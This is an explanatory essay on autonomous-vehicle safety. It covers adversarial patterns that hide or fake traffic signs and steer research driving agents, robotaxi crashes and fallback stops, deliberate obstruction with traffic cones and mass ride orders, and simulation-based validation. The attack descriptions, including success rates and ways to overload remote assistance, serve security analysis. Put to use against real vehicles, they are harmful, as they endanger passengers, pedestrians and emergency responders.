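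The team ran each combination only three times. After three failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. They argue that more runs would probably not have changed the results, since no combination produced both successes and failures, and that a longer session would have changed the light. They also estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is too high because it counts all the sales of five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four.

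The test also measured only the display. A driver who is watching the road will still see a stop sign with stickers on it.

### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars kept detected signs in memory, which the research networks did not do. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign, and waited up to a minute before driving past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds and cleared it only after passing its position. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds.

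Because of this memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign must fool the network at every moment when it could recognise and store the sign, but he has to fool it only once to make a false sign appear.

The team turned this into two measures of success for the whole system. Let d be the distance from which the network normally recognises the sign, v the car's speed, and t the shortest time it needs to memorise a sign. The approach then contains m = d/(vt) moments at which the car could store it. Researchers usually divide the distance into n equal bands and measure a success rate f for each band i. The measures are

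hiding = f₁^(m/n) · f₂^(m/n) · … · fₙ^(m/n)

appearing = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(m/n) · (1 − f₂)^(m/n) · … · (1 − fₙ)^(m/n)

If the rate is the same at every distance, they reduce to fᵐ and 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ. In a simplified example, a hiding attack has a 90 per cent chance of working at any one moment, an appearing attack has a 10 per cent chance, and each moment is an independent trial.

| Moments before the car passes | Hidden throughout (90% each) | Appears at least once (10% each) |
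|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

With ten moments, the attack that looked nine times as good is only about half as likely to succeed as the other. At equal rates per moment, an appearing attack is always at least as likely to succeed as a hiding attack, because hiding has to work at every moment and appearing has to work at only one or more. For example, with five moments and a rate of 50 per cent, hiding works about 3 per cent of the time and appearing about 97 per cent.

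The researchers applied these measures to outdoor footage of attacks on research networks, using speeds of 25 to 35 miles an hour. With white-box access, the 2018 attack hid the sign in 56.8 per cent of frames on average, but its calculated success rate against a car with memory was 6.6 per cent. The corresponding figures were 87.1 and 45.1 per cent for the 2019 attack, and 47.5 and 5.2 per cent for the 2022 attack. When the attacks had to transfer to other networks, they hid the sign in an average of 39.1 per cent of frames, and their calculated success rate averaged 12.6 per cent of approaches.

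The results for appearing attacks were the opposite. The 2019 paper included both a hiding attack and an appearing attack. With white-box access, the hiding attack fooled the network in about three times as many frames, but once the calculation includes memory, the appearing attack succeeds 87.6 per cent of the time and the hiding attack 45.1 per cent. On other networks the figures are 64.2 and 12.4 per cent. A fairly crude pattern may also be enough for an appearing attack. One refinement improved an appearing attack's average success rate per frame by 22 per cent, but raised its calculated success against a car with memory only from 98.2 to 100 per cent.

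If the model of memory is right, tests on the network alone therefore overstated how easy it is to hide a sign and how hard it is to make a false one appear. A defence against hiding needs to make the car detect the real sign only once during the approach, whereas a defence against false signs must reject them every time. The memory that protects a car from hiding attacks also prolongs the effect of false signs, much as a GPS receiver can keep using false orbit data after the spoofer is out of range.

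The evidence on appearing attacks is weaker, because the team tried only hiding attacks on the real cars. The high figures for appearing attacks are calculated from research networks. The formula also assumes that the outcome at each moment is independent of the others, but a network that misses a sign at one moment may well miss it at the next, because the pattern, the light and the angle have hardly changed. If every moment had the same outcome, the two attacks in the table would stay at 90 and 10 per cent however long the approach lasted. The rates for real cars probably lie between these figures and the formula's.

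Memory does not explain the results on the cars very well either. The one car without it resisted all six stop-sign patterns, while the car fooled by two of them remembers stop signs. Poor transfer between the public networks and the makers' own is at least as good an explanation for most of the failed attacks, and the team call memory only one potential major factor.

The slow driving may also have made the attacks look weaker than they are. At 5 miles an hour a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, and at 30 it takes less than 4. A car with memory therefore had about six times as many chances to detect the sign as it would have on an ordinary street.

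### Models that drive from the camera picture

The sign readers in these cars only read signs and pass on the result. Many newer research systems are end-to-end, meaning a neural network takes in the camera picture and produces a planned path, or even steering and braking commands. Such a system may have no separate list of signs to protect, and anything in view could influence where it goes.

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested three research driving agents in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They assumed an attacker who knows the camera network completely, but not the software around it. The attacker can put up one printed pattern, but cannot change it afterwards or touch the other sensors. Patterns designed to stop the car worked on all three agents. Patterns designed to steer it failed on TCP and NEAT,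 the two agents for which the team report steering results.

The steering patterns did fool the networks. On a straight road, for example, the TCP network planned a left turn, but the car kept going straight. TCP has a fixed rule that compares the planned direction with the next GPS point on the route and steers towards that point if the two differ too much. When the researchers switched the rule off, the car left its lane. NEAT has a similar rule, but the attack on it failed even with the rule off, probably because of the controller that converts the planned path into steering. In at least 30 per cent of locations in one simulated town, the TCP rule alone made a steering attack impossible.

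A simple rule with a second source of information protected better than anything in the network. But the rule relies on satellite position, which the Texas researchers had shown they could fake, and the threat model excluded such faking. The stopping attacks may also be harder to reproduce on a street. In the simulator, the lighting effects bleached the pattern's colours in daylight, so the team turned them off for the pattern, which can't be done for a printed poster.

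A fixed pattern is a weak test of such rules, because an attacker might adjust the pattern as the car responds. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim with a screen on the back of his car. He watches the victim through a rear camera and changes the picture to steer the victim's car to a destination he has chosen, without a crash. The attack worked on 34 of 39 routes against TCP, one of the agents that had resisted steering in the earlier study, and on the same number against SimLingo, a newer agent built on a language model. On routes with three junctions, success fell to 10 of 13 for both agents.

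Sun and colleagues attribute most of the failures to simulator crashes, traffic lights, other vehicles and narrow roads. The steering changed in the intended direction after about three-quarters of the switches between pictures, so the attacker could tolerate mistakes as long as he could correct them. In their main threat model, he has the victim's network or one that behaves like it, but not its planned route or live output. They also consider an attacker who has no access and relies on transfer. The two TCP results come from different routes and simulator versions, so they do not prove that adapting the picture made the difference. But they show that one agent's resistance to a fixed pattern is poor evidence that nobody can steer it off its route.

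*Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) also targeted SimLingo, trying to make it mistake a pattern on pedestrians' clothes for a stop sign. SimLingo was the only one of the 27 agents available to the team that stopped properly at real stop signs. The team designed the pattern on a different, public network and disguised it as a red camellia. One pedestrian wearing it never made the car stop in ten runs. Two pedestrians wearing half the pattern each also failed when they stood still. When they walked along the pavement in step with the car, it stopped for a supposed stop sign in five out of ten runs.

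The control runs weaken the evidence that the adversarial pattern itself stopped the car. Two walking pedestrians wearing a plain picture of the flower stopped it in three of ten runs, and two with nothing printed on their clothes stopped it in one of ten. With so few runs, chance could easily explain the difference between five stops with the adversarial pattern and three with the plain flower. On the public network, the adversarial pattern had worked 32.57 per cent of the time and the plain flower 0.66 per cent, so the flower would have seemed harmless in a component test. In the whole system, a plain print that stayed in view stopped the car almost as often as the attack did, and Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues point out that somebody could wear one innocently. A red flower on a shirt would then belong among the situation assumptions as well as in the threat model.

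Researchers have tested some of these attacks on real vehicles, but only small ones. Sun and colleagues tried theirs indoors on a model car, using a phone as the screen, and also report success. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, ran several kinds of attack on two research vehicles that travel at one or two metres a second. Their attacker has already broken into the car's software and can alter the pictures, the steering commands or the timing. One attack needs no such access. It uses a projector to throw false lane lines onto the floor, and it made the vehicle steer far off its normal course. Testing with real motors and a real camera removes some of the doubts about simulation, but these vehicles rely on a single camera and had no special defences, so they lack most of the software that determined whether attacks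 succeeded on larger systems.

End-to-end driving seems to give attackers more options, because a picture can now influence the route as well as the reading of a sign. The rest of the car still matters, since fixed rules and controllers decided the outcome of several attacks. All four studies used research software in a simulator or on a small vehicle, so it is unknown how much of this applies to production cars that drive end-to-end. In Wong and colleagues' tests, stopping was the easiest behavior to cause, and it is also what designers usually want a car to do when something is wrong.

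## Robotaxis that stop when they are unsure

Robotaxi companies make their cars stop when something is wrong because nobody can write a correct response to every situation on a public road. If the software cannot handle a situation, the car may pull over and park, stop where it is, or wait for a remote worker to answer a question. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that companies generally program their cars to stop and request remote assistance when unsure. At Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, "fleet response" agents answer these questions from the driving software, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

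Letting the car stop when it is unsure makes the designers' task much smaller. They can aim to guarantee that it either behaves correctly or stops, rather than that it behaves correctly in every situation. The same few fallback actions then cover a flooded street, a fallen tree and many situations nobody has listed. They also let other people, such as firefighters and cyclists, learn what the car will do.

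The smaller guarantee still assumes that the software detects when it is unsure, that the stop itself does no harm, and that somebody can soon get the car moving again. Engineers don't agree on what counts as a safe stop. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum requirement to SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation. He says a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3, which relies on a human to take over. Robotaxi companies describe their cars as level 4, which requires the car to reach a safe stop by itself.

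### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian away from a crossing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, was running Uber's experimental driving software, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence of events.

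The software classified each object and predicted its path from its type and recent positions. The designers had not allowed for jaywalking, so the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crossing. It could still have predicted the pedestrian's path from her movement if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian, but the classification kept changing, and each time the software discarded her earlier positions and started again.

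| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
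| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second, because Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert her. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. In such cases it was designed to sound an alarm and slow gradually rather than brake as hard as it could. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

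Discarding the woman's earlier positions did more harm than the one-second delay in braking. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the emergency began. Even braking at once within those limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 miles an hour.

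But when the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away. Braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to build up fully. In that time the car would have travelled about 26 metres and slowed from 20 to 15 metres per second. It would then have needed another 16 metres to stop, for a total of 42. A correct prediction then could have prevented the crash without breaking either limit.

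The fallback was a human operator, whom Uber expected to watch the road continuously. She spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down at the centre console, where she had put her phone, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and linked several contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, but a long driving record is weak evidence of safety in situations it may not include.

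After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a collision. Uber also stopped switching off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Those simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they probably overstate how well the system would have performed.

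### San Francisco, 2023: pulling over with a person underneath

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. Carrier Management (2024) describes an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted this. The robotaxi braked slightly, hit her, and ran over her with its left wheel before stopping. It then caused further injuries by moving to what its software treated as a safer place.

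The software then had to either keep the car where it was or pull it over. Cruise told NHTSA in its recall report that its cars made this choice after every collision and in many cases pulled out of traffic. Pulling over is sensible after a scraped door, since a car stopped in a live lane may cause a second crash. But it assumes that the software has correctly identified what the car hit and located that person or object.

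Exponent found errors on both points. The software registered a side impact instead of a frontal one, so the car drove on for about 20 feet at 7.7 miles an hour, dragging the woman underneath it. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera from the impact to the final stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her. The software also had the wrong position for the car, which was already in the lane beside the kerb and did not need to pull over. Exponent found nothing wrong with the sensors. The woman survived with severe injuries.

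California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and in November Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. Its description of the defect to NHTSA mentions a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground in the path of the AV". According to NHTSA's recall notice, Cruise updated its supervised test cars over the air and promised to repair the driverless ones before they returned to service. Fortune (2024) reports that in early communications with some regulators, Cruise said that the car stopped after hitting the woman but did not mention that it dragged her. Regulators can learn from field evidence only if the company shares it. Cruise later ceased operations, so there is little field evidence of how well the correction works.

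### San Francisco, 2025: hundreds of cars and one queue

The Cruise crash is a reason to leave a car where it stopped until somebody has looked at it. The power cut of 20 December 2025 showed what can happen when many cars stay stopped at once. A fire at a substation cut electricity to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the answer before going. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company adopted these checks out of caution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The checks relied on the assumption that only a few cars would need an answer at once.

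In a filing with California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The first lights failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5.55 p.m. and sent cars to park or return to depots.

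The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the commission's rules count as needing outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The total includes cars held up by ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals. Some press and official accounts also overstate the effect by reporting 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which confuses the number of stops with the number of cars.

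A simple model shows how a small team can cope for hours and then fall far behind. Suppose N cars share k remote assistants, each answer takes s minutes, and a car drives for Z minutes between questions. If the assistants are busy all the time, a car's average wait, including the answer itself, is about

W = N·s/k − Z

A hypothetical fleet has 800 cars and 20 assistants, who each take one minute to answer a question. On a normal day, each car might send a question every two hours, so the assistants receive about seven questions a minute and can answer 20. In a power cut, each car might send a question after every 10 minutes of driving. The assistants can still answer only 20 a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 40 minutes and spends 30 of those minutes waiting. Doubling the number of assistants cuts the wait to 10 minutes. Changing the software so that each car sends a question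 only after every 40 minutes of driving removes nearly all of the wait.

These numbers are invented, but Waymo's real team was also small. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. A real queue can also be worse than the formula predicts, because waiting cars get in one another's way. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the power cut, and suggests that poor handling of the queue might have made delays keep growing.

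CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives another explanation, that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Waymo's filing does not mention this, and the cars drove normally for hours before requests surged, which fits an overloaded queue better. Both could have happened at once, since a car with a poor connection also has to wait.

The same overload affected people trying to move the cars. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that San Francisco's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's line for first responders, with one wait lasting 53 minutes. KQED reports that Waymo's own crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 vehicles and that first responders had to move two more. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the commission stalled cars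 had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

Koopman called this an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. In satellite navigation terms, it was a common-cause failure, because one fire produced hundreds of requests that normally arrive separately. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for such events.

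Waymo made two main corrections. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as having a power cut so that cars there send fewer requests. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told city supervisors that in a regional power cut the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Marking a region should shorten the queue considerably, but it removes a human check at the junctions where Waymo once thought one worthwhile, and it depends on staff marking the right area in time.

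On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco's Presidio park, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). A fix for dark traffic lights would not have helped, because heavy traffic was holding the cars up. Koopman had argued after the power cut that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could knock out traffic lights, block roads and take down the phone network on the same day.

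### Traffic cones and other obstruction

Once people know what makes a robotaxi stop, they can stop one on purpose. In July 2023, Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco activist group that opposed the expansion of robotaxi services, began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars. Each car stayed where it was until somebody took the cone off. The group published videos showing how to do it. Waymo called the tactic vandalism and said it would report interference with its cars to the police.

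Other people have used the same behaviour for other purposes. In September 2024, two men in San Francisco kept a Waymo from moving by standing in front of it and demanded the phone number of the woman inside. In 2025, about 50 people ordered Waymos to the same dead-end street at once as a prank. Riley Walz, the programmer who organised it, said Waymo responded by switching off pick-ups in the surrounding streets until the next morning.

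A stationary car also exposes its passengers to danger. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports a vandalism incident that left a Waymo passenger "helpless and in grave danger". Waymo generally advises passengers in a car that cannot proceed to stay seated with their seat belts on, though they may use their own judgement and get out. That is good advice if the main danger is passing traffic, but much less so if somebody is attacking the car.

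None of these people broke into a computer, but a conventional threat model for a robotaxi would include an attacker who does. US Senator Ed Markey describes such an attacker in Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026), warning that hostile actors could physically take over an overseas remote assistance centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". Waymo describes its agents as answering questions, which would give an intruder less power than Markey fears, but the threat still belongs in the model.

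The list of threats would probably not have included traffic cones used to stop a robotaxi. Regulation 155 covers threats to electrical and electronic components, and ISO 21448 excludes deliberate abuse, so neither covers the cones or the thief who stands in front of a delivery van.

The scoring method would have given an attack with a cone a high risk score if somebody had entered it. The attack needs no time, expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment. Even if analysts added 4 points for having to find a car in the street, the total would be 4, and anything up to 13 counts as highly feasible. If they rated the impact as major because the car might block an ambulance, the risk would be 4 out of 5. The weakness is in the earlier steps, where analysts list electronic assets and ways to compromise them.

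Mass ordering is a less clear-cut case. Waymo's engineers may well have considered a flood of orders, since companies that run websites routinely plan for floods of requests meant to overload them. But defences against such floods are usually designed to detect fake users, and everybody in the 2025 prank could have been an ordinary customer with a valid account.

An organised group could do more harm than any of these incidents did by overloading the shared queue. If 100 people put cones on 100 cars within a few minutes, the cars might send more requests than Waymo had remote operators in March 2026. Cars in other cities could then wait longer for answers too, because the same team serves the whole country. Jain told the supervisors that Waymo can increase remote assistance as demand changes. That helps with a rise Waymo can forecast, but attackers would choose a moment when it did not expect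 one, or when a power cut had already filled the queue.

### A car in a crowded market square

A company could make its cars harder to exploit by making them less cautious or less predictable. Abeywickrama and colleagues use the car in the market square to show that safety and progress can conflict, and the same example shows how this change would make the cars less safe.

Suppose that the car moves only when it has a clear gap of τ seconds, and that people cross in front of it at random, on average λ of them per second. A standard result from traffic theory gives the average wait for a long enough gap as

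(e^(λτ) − λτ − 1)/λ

The table compares a cautious car that needs a gap of 10 seconds with a more assertive one that creeps forward and needs only 4.

| Somebody crosses on average every | Wait for a 10-second gap | Wait for a 4-second gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 7 seconds | 1 second |
| 5 seconds | 22 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 4.7 minutes | 9 seconds |
| 1 second | 6.1 hours | 50 seconds |

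In a busy market, the cautious car really could wait until closing time, while the assertive one gets through in under a minute.

A person who wants to stop the car can time his crossings instead of crossing at random. Walking past every nine seconds is enough to hold the cautious car all day. He can block the assertive car by standing in front of it, because it must still stop before it touches him. Making the car more assertive therefore helps with crowds but does little against deliberate blocking.

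The remaining option is to make the car's response unpredictable, so that a blocker can't be sure it will stop, but this works only if the car sometimes fails to brake, and no regulator should approve a car designed to do that. Human drivers already have some of this protection, because few people will step in front of a stranger's car and trust the driver to brake. If a robotaxi always brakes, people will learn that they can block it safely even when it moves toward them.

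Even milder randomness makes certification harder. If a car's response to the same scene varies, a tester can infer little from one good run and needs many to show that a dangerous response is rare. Randomness also makes the car harder to predict for people outside it, such as a firefighter who steps in front of a robotaxi to keep it away from a hose and needs to know that it will stop.

It seems better to keep the braking rule fixed and public and make obstruction less rewarding. Waymo reportedly did this in response to the mass order, cutting off the pranksters' supply of cars without changing how the cars drove. Operators can also route cars away from a street where several have stopped, send staff to free them, and give the police video of whoever placed the cones. They can vary these measures without making the cars less predictable to pedestrians. The measures work best against people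 who want a ride, a laugh or cargo, but protesters who want publicity may welcome a visit from the police.

Quick recovery helps whether a stop was caused deliberately or by an accident or power cut. A California law gave robotaxi companies until 1 July 2026 to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. San Francisco's emergency and fire departments also want Waymo's software to receive their "avoid the area" notices automatically, but at a hearing in March 2026 the company would not commit to this and gave no figure for the extra staff it had hired to handle surges. Keeping that number private might make an attack on the queue harder to plan, but it prevents the city from judging whether Waymo has enough people for the next emergency.

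## What simulated driving can show about real roads

Regulators who want evidence that robotaxis can handle an earthquake will have to get some of it from simulation, since no company can stage an earthquake. Simulation is just as necessary for ordinary driving, because fatal crashes are so rare that a company could not measure their rate on the road before putting its cars into service.

### The distance a test fleet would have to drive

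In 2013 Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far automated cars would have to go to show that they do no worse. Let F be the chance of a death on any one mile, and treat the miles as independent. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers, a company must drive so far that cars with the human rate would have had only a 5 per cent chance of getting there without a death:

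(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F

If F is 1.09 in 100 million, n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

This is a minimum, because it assumes that no one dies. By the same reasoning, a single death raises the distance to about 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 580 million. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, the company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. It would take even longer if the cars were safer, because deaths would be rarer. Injuries are much easier to study, because at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the first formula gives only about 4 million miles.

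Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the 275 million miles in the calculation. But the company says this is still too few to test its record on deaths, and it does not publish deaths as a separate category. The calculation also requires that the 275 million miles be free of deaths, and it compares them with a human rate that covers every kind of road and vehicle in the country. Waymo has changed its software many times, so no single version has driven close to the full distance.

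One objection to this calculation is that it ignores everything a company knows about a car before the first mile. A researcher on the System Safety mailing list, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that nobody would develop such a vehicle without abundant precautions, so the driving should be judged by how much it adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. Suppose a new car is either ten times safer than human drivers or three times more dangerous, and it drives 100 million miles without a death. The safe car would do this about 90 per cent of the time and the dangerous one about 4 per cent. If engineers had good reason beforehand to put the chance of a dangerous car at 10 per cent, the driving lowers that chance to about 0.5 per cent. If they could only justify an estimate of 50 per cent, the driving lowers it to about 4 per cent.

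The driving is the same in both cases, so the eightfold difference comes entirely from the earlier evidence. The researcher accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence. A good simulation is one of the few ways to justify that initial confidence.

### Replays, searches and reweighting

A computer can simulate thousands of cars at once, but simulating ordinary traffic wastes most of that effort because most miles are uneventful. Engineers therefore choose which situations to simulate.

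Simulations can replay real crashes with the software in place of one of the drivers. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the one who had to respond. The first figure is not very surprising, since a car that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights will not start a crash that began with speeding or a missed light. The second is more informative, but it depends on the assumption that the other driver would have acted the same way if the car in front had braked sooner.

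Replays also contain only the crashes that human drivers have had. Uber's test car in Tempe discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions every time it reclassified her. Human drivers don't make this mistake, so replaying their crashes would have been unlikely to reveal it.

Engineers can find mistakes of this kind by letting a program vary the traffic, timing and weather until the car fails. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning as one method that actively exposes failures. Feng and colleagues described this method in *Nature* in 2023. It trains the surrounding traffic to create dangerous situations for the car, and speeds up the training by leaving out the long stretches in which no crash is possible. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses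 the same technique to build test environments.

A search produces a list of failures but not a failure rate. A car with 50 known failures may be safer than a car with five, if the 50 depend on situations that hardly ever arise. To get a rate, engineers have to put the natural frequencies back in, and the usual way to do this is importance sampling. They make dangerous events common in the simulator, then count each run at a weight

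w = p/q

where p is how often such an event occurs on real roads and q how often it occurs in the simulator. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of the runs that ended in a crash, divided by the number of runs.

In an invented example, cars that cut in front of an automated car leave plenty of room 99.9 per cent of the time and very little room 0.1 per cent of the time. The automated car never crashes when it has plenty of room and crashes 2 per cent of the time when it has very little, so its true rate is 2 crashes per 100,000 cut-ins.

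| | Natural traffic | Accelerated traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cut-ins | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Tight cut-ins among them | 10 | 5,000 |
| Expected crashes | 0.2 | 100 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.002 |
| Expected estimate per 100,000 | 2, but usually 0 | 2 |

The engineers would probably see no crashes in natural traffic and learn very little. In accelerated traffic they see about a hundred, enough to estimate the crash rate to within roughly 20 per cent. They would need 5 million natural cut-ins to see that many, so the method is 500 times faster.

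The speed-up in the table assumes certain conditions, as does any larger speed-up claimed for a cleverer method. One is that the engineers know how often each situation occurs on real roads. If tight cut-ins really make up 0.3 per cent of the total, the true crash rate is three times the estimate, even if the simulator is otherwise perfect.

Testers must also know which events to make more common. Suppose that once in 100,000 cut-ins a mattress falls off the other car's roof, always when there is plenty of room, and the automated car always crashes. This raises the true crash rate from 2 to 3 per 100,000 cut-ins. The accelerated traffic has only half as many roomy cut-ins, so a mattress appears in only about 5 per cent of test programmes of this size. The other 95 per cent give an estimate of about 2 and miss a third of the crashes. When a mattress does appear, its crash has a weight of about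 2, and the estimate jumps to about 22. The estimates are right on average, but any single one is wrong, and usually too low. If the simulator doesn't include falling mattresses, every programme gives an estimate of about 2.

As with the displaced shelves in the warehouse, past frequencies don't predict how often an event will happen once somebody causes it on purpose. Against a driver who cuts in tightly every time, the car's crash rate is 2 per cent, a thousand times the published estimate. Both figures come from the same 10,000 runs. A security team should therefore ask for the unweighted results, which show how the car handles each dangerous situation once it occurs.

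*Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* scores a system on 118 cases of 15 seconds each, about half an hour of driving, and converts the passes and failures into an accident rate by weighting the cases. The cases are meant to be the most representative and safety-relevant ones, so that testing does not require billions of miles. A developer could run such a test every night, which makes it valuable for catching software changes that break something. But its estimated rate for rare crashes depends almost entirely on the weights, because half an hour of driving cannot contain much information about events that happen once in millions of miles. A developer who knows the 118 cases can also tune the car to pass them.

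### Small errors near a collision

All of these methods assume that the simulated car behaves as the real one would. Even a small difference between the two can change a result. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, about 34 miles an hour, when a pedestrian steps out, and it takes 0.3 seconds to react before braking. In the simulator it slows at 7 metres per second squared, but on a slightly worn road surface the real car manages only 6, so it travels about 2.7 metres farther before stopping.

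| Distance to the pedestrian | In the simulator | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| 18 metres | Hits at 13 mph | Hits at 18 mph |
| 22 metres | Stops in time | Hits at 9 mph |
| 26 metres | Stops in time | Stops in time |

The simulator is wrong about whether there is a collision only when the pedestrian is between about 20.6 and 23.2 metres away. If the tests spread the distance evenly from 10 to 60 metres, it is wrong in about 5 per cent of them, and an engineer might reasonably call it accurate. But accelerated testing concentrates on close calls. If all the tests place the pedestrian between 18 and 25 metres away, the same simulator is wrong in 38 per cent. The testing methods that save the most miles therefore need the most accurate simulator, and average accuracy on ordinary driving is a poor guide to whether a simulator is good enough for them.

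Braking is one of the easier things to model, but cameras and laser scanners are harder because the simulator must reproduce how low sun, spray or a dirty lens affects the image and how the software responds. Many simulations avoid this problem by giving the car perfect information about its surroundings, as Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash did. Such a test can show that the car would brake correctly after detecting a pedestrian, but it can't show that the car would detect the pedestrian in the first place.

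The same simulated test can also give different results from run to run. A simulator often runs its physics, its sensors and the driving software as separate programs in parallel, and small differences in their timing can change the result when the margin is narrow. Suppose a car fails a certain test in 20 per cent of runs. An engineer who runs it once will probably see a pass, and needs 14 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Engineers can also mistake this variation for progress. If a company runs 100 such tests once each on an old version of its software and once on a new version that is no better, about 16 tests will appear fixed and another 16 will appear broken.

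Running the same test in a second simulator is an easy check, because different results mean that at least one simulator is wrong. But both may be wrong in the same way and still agree, for example because both treat a pedestrian's movements as fixed in advance. Three sensors that all depend on GPS have the same weakness. Adding a third simulator with the same assumption would not reveal the error.

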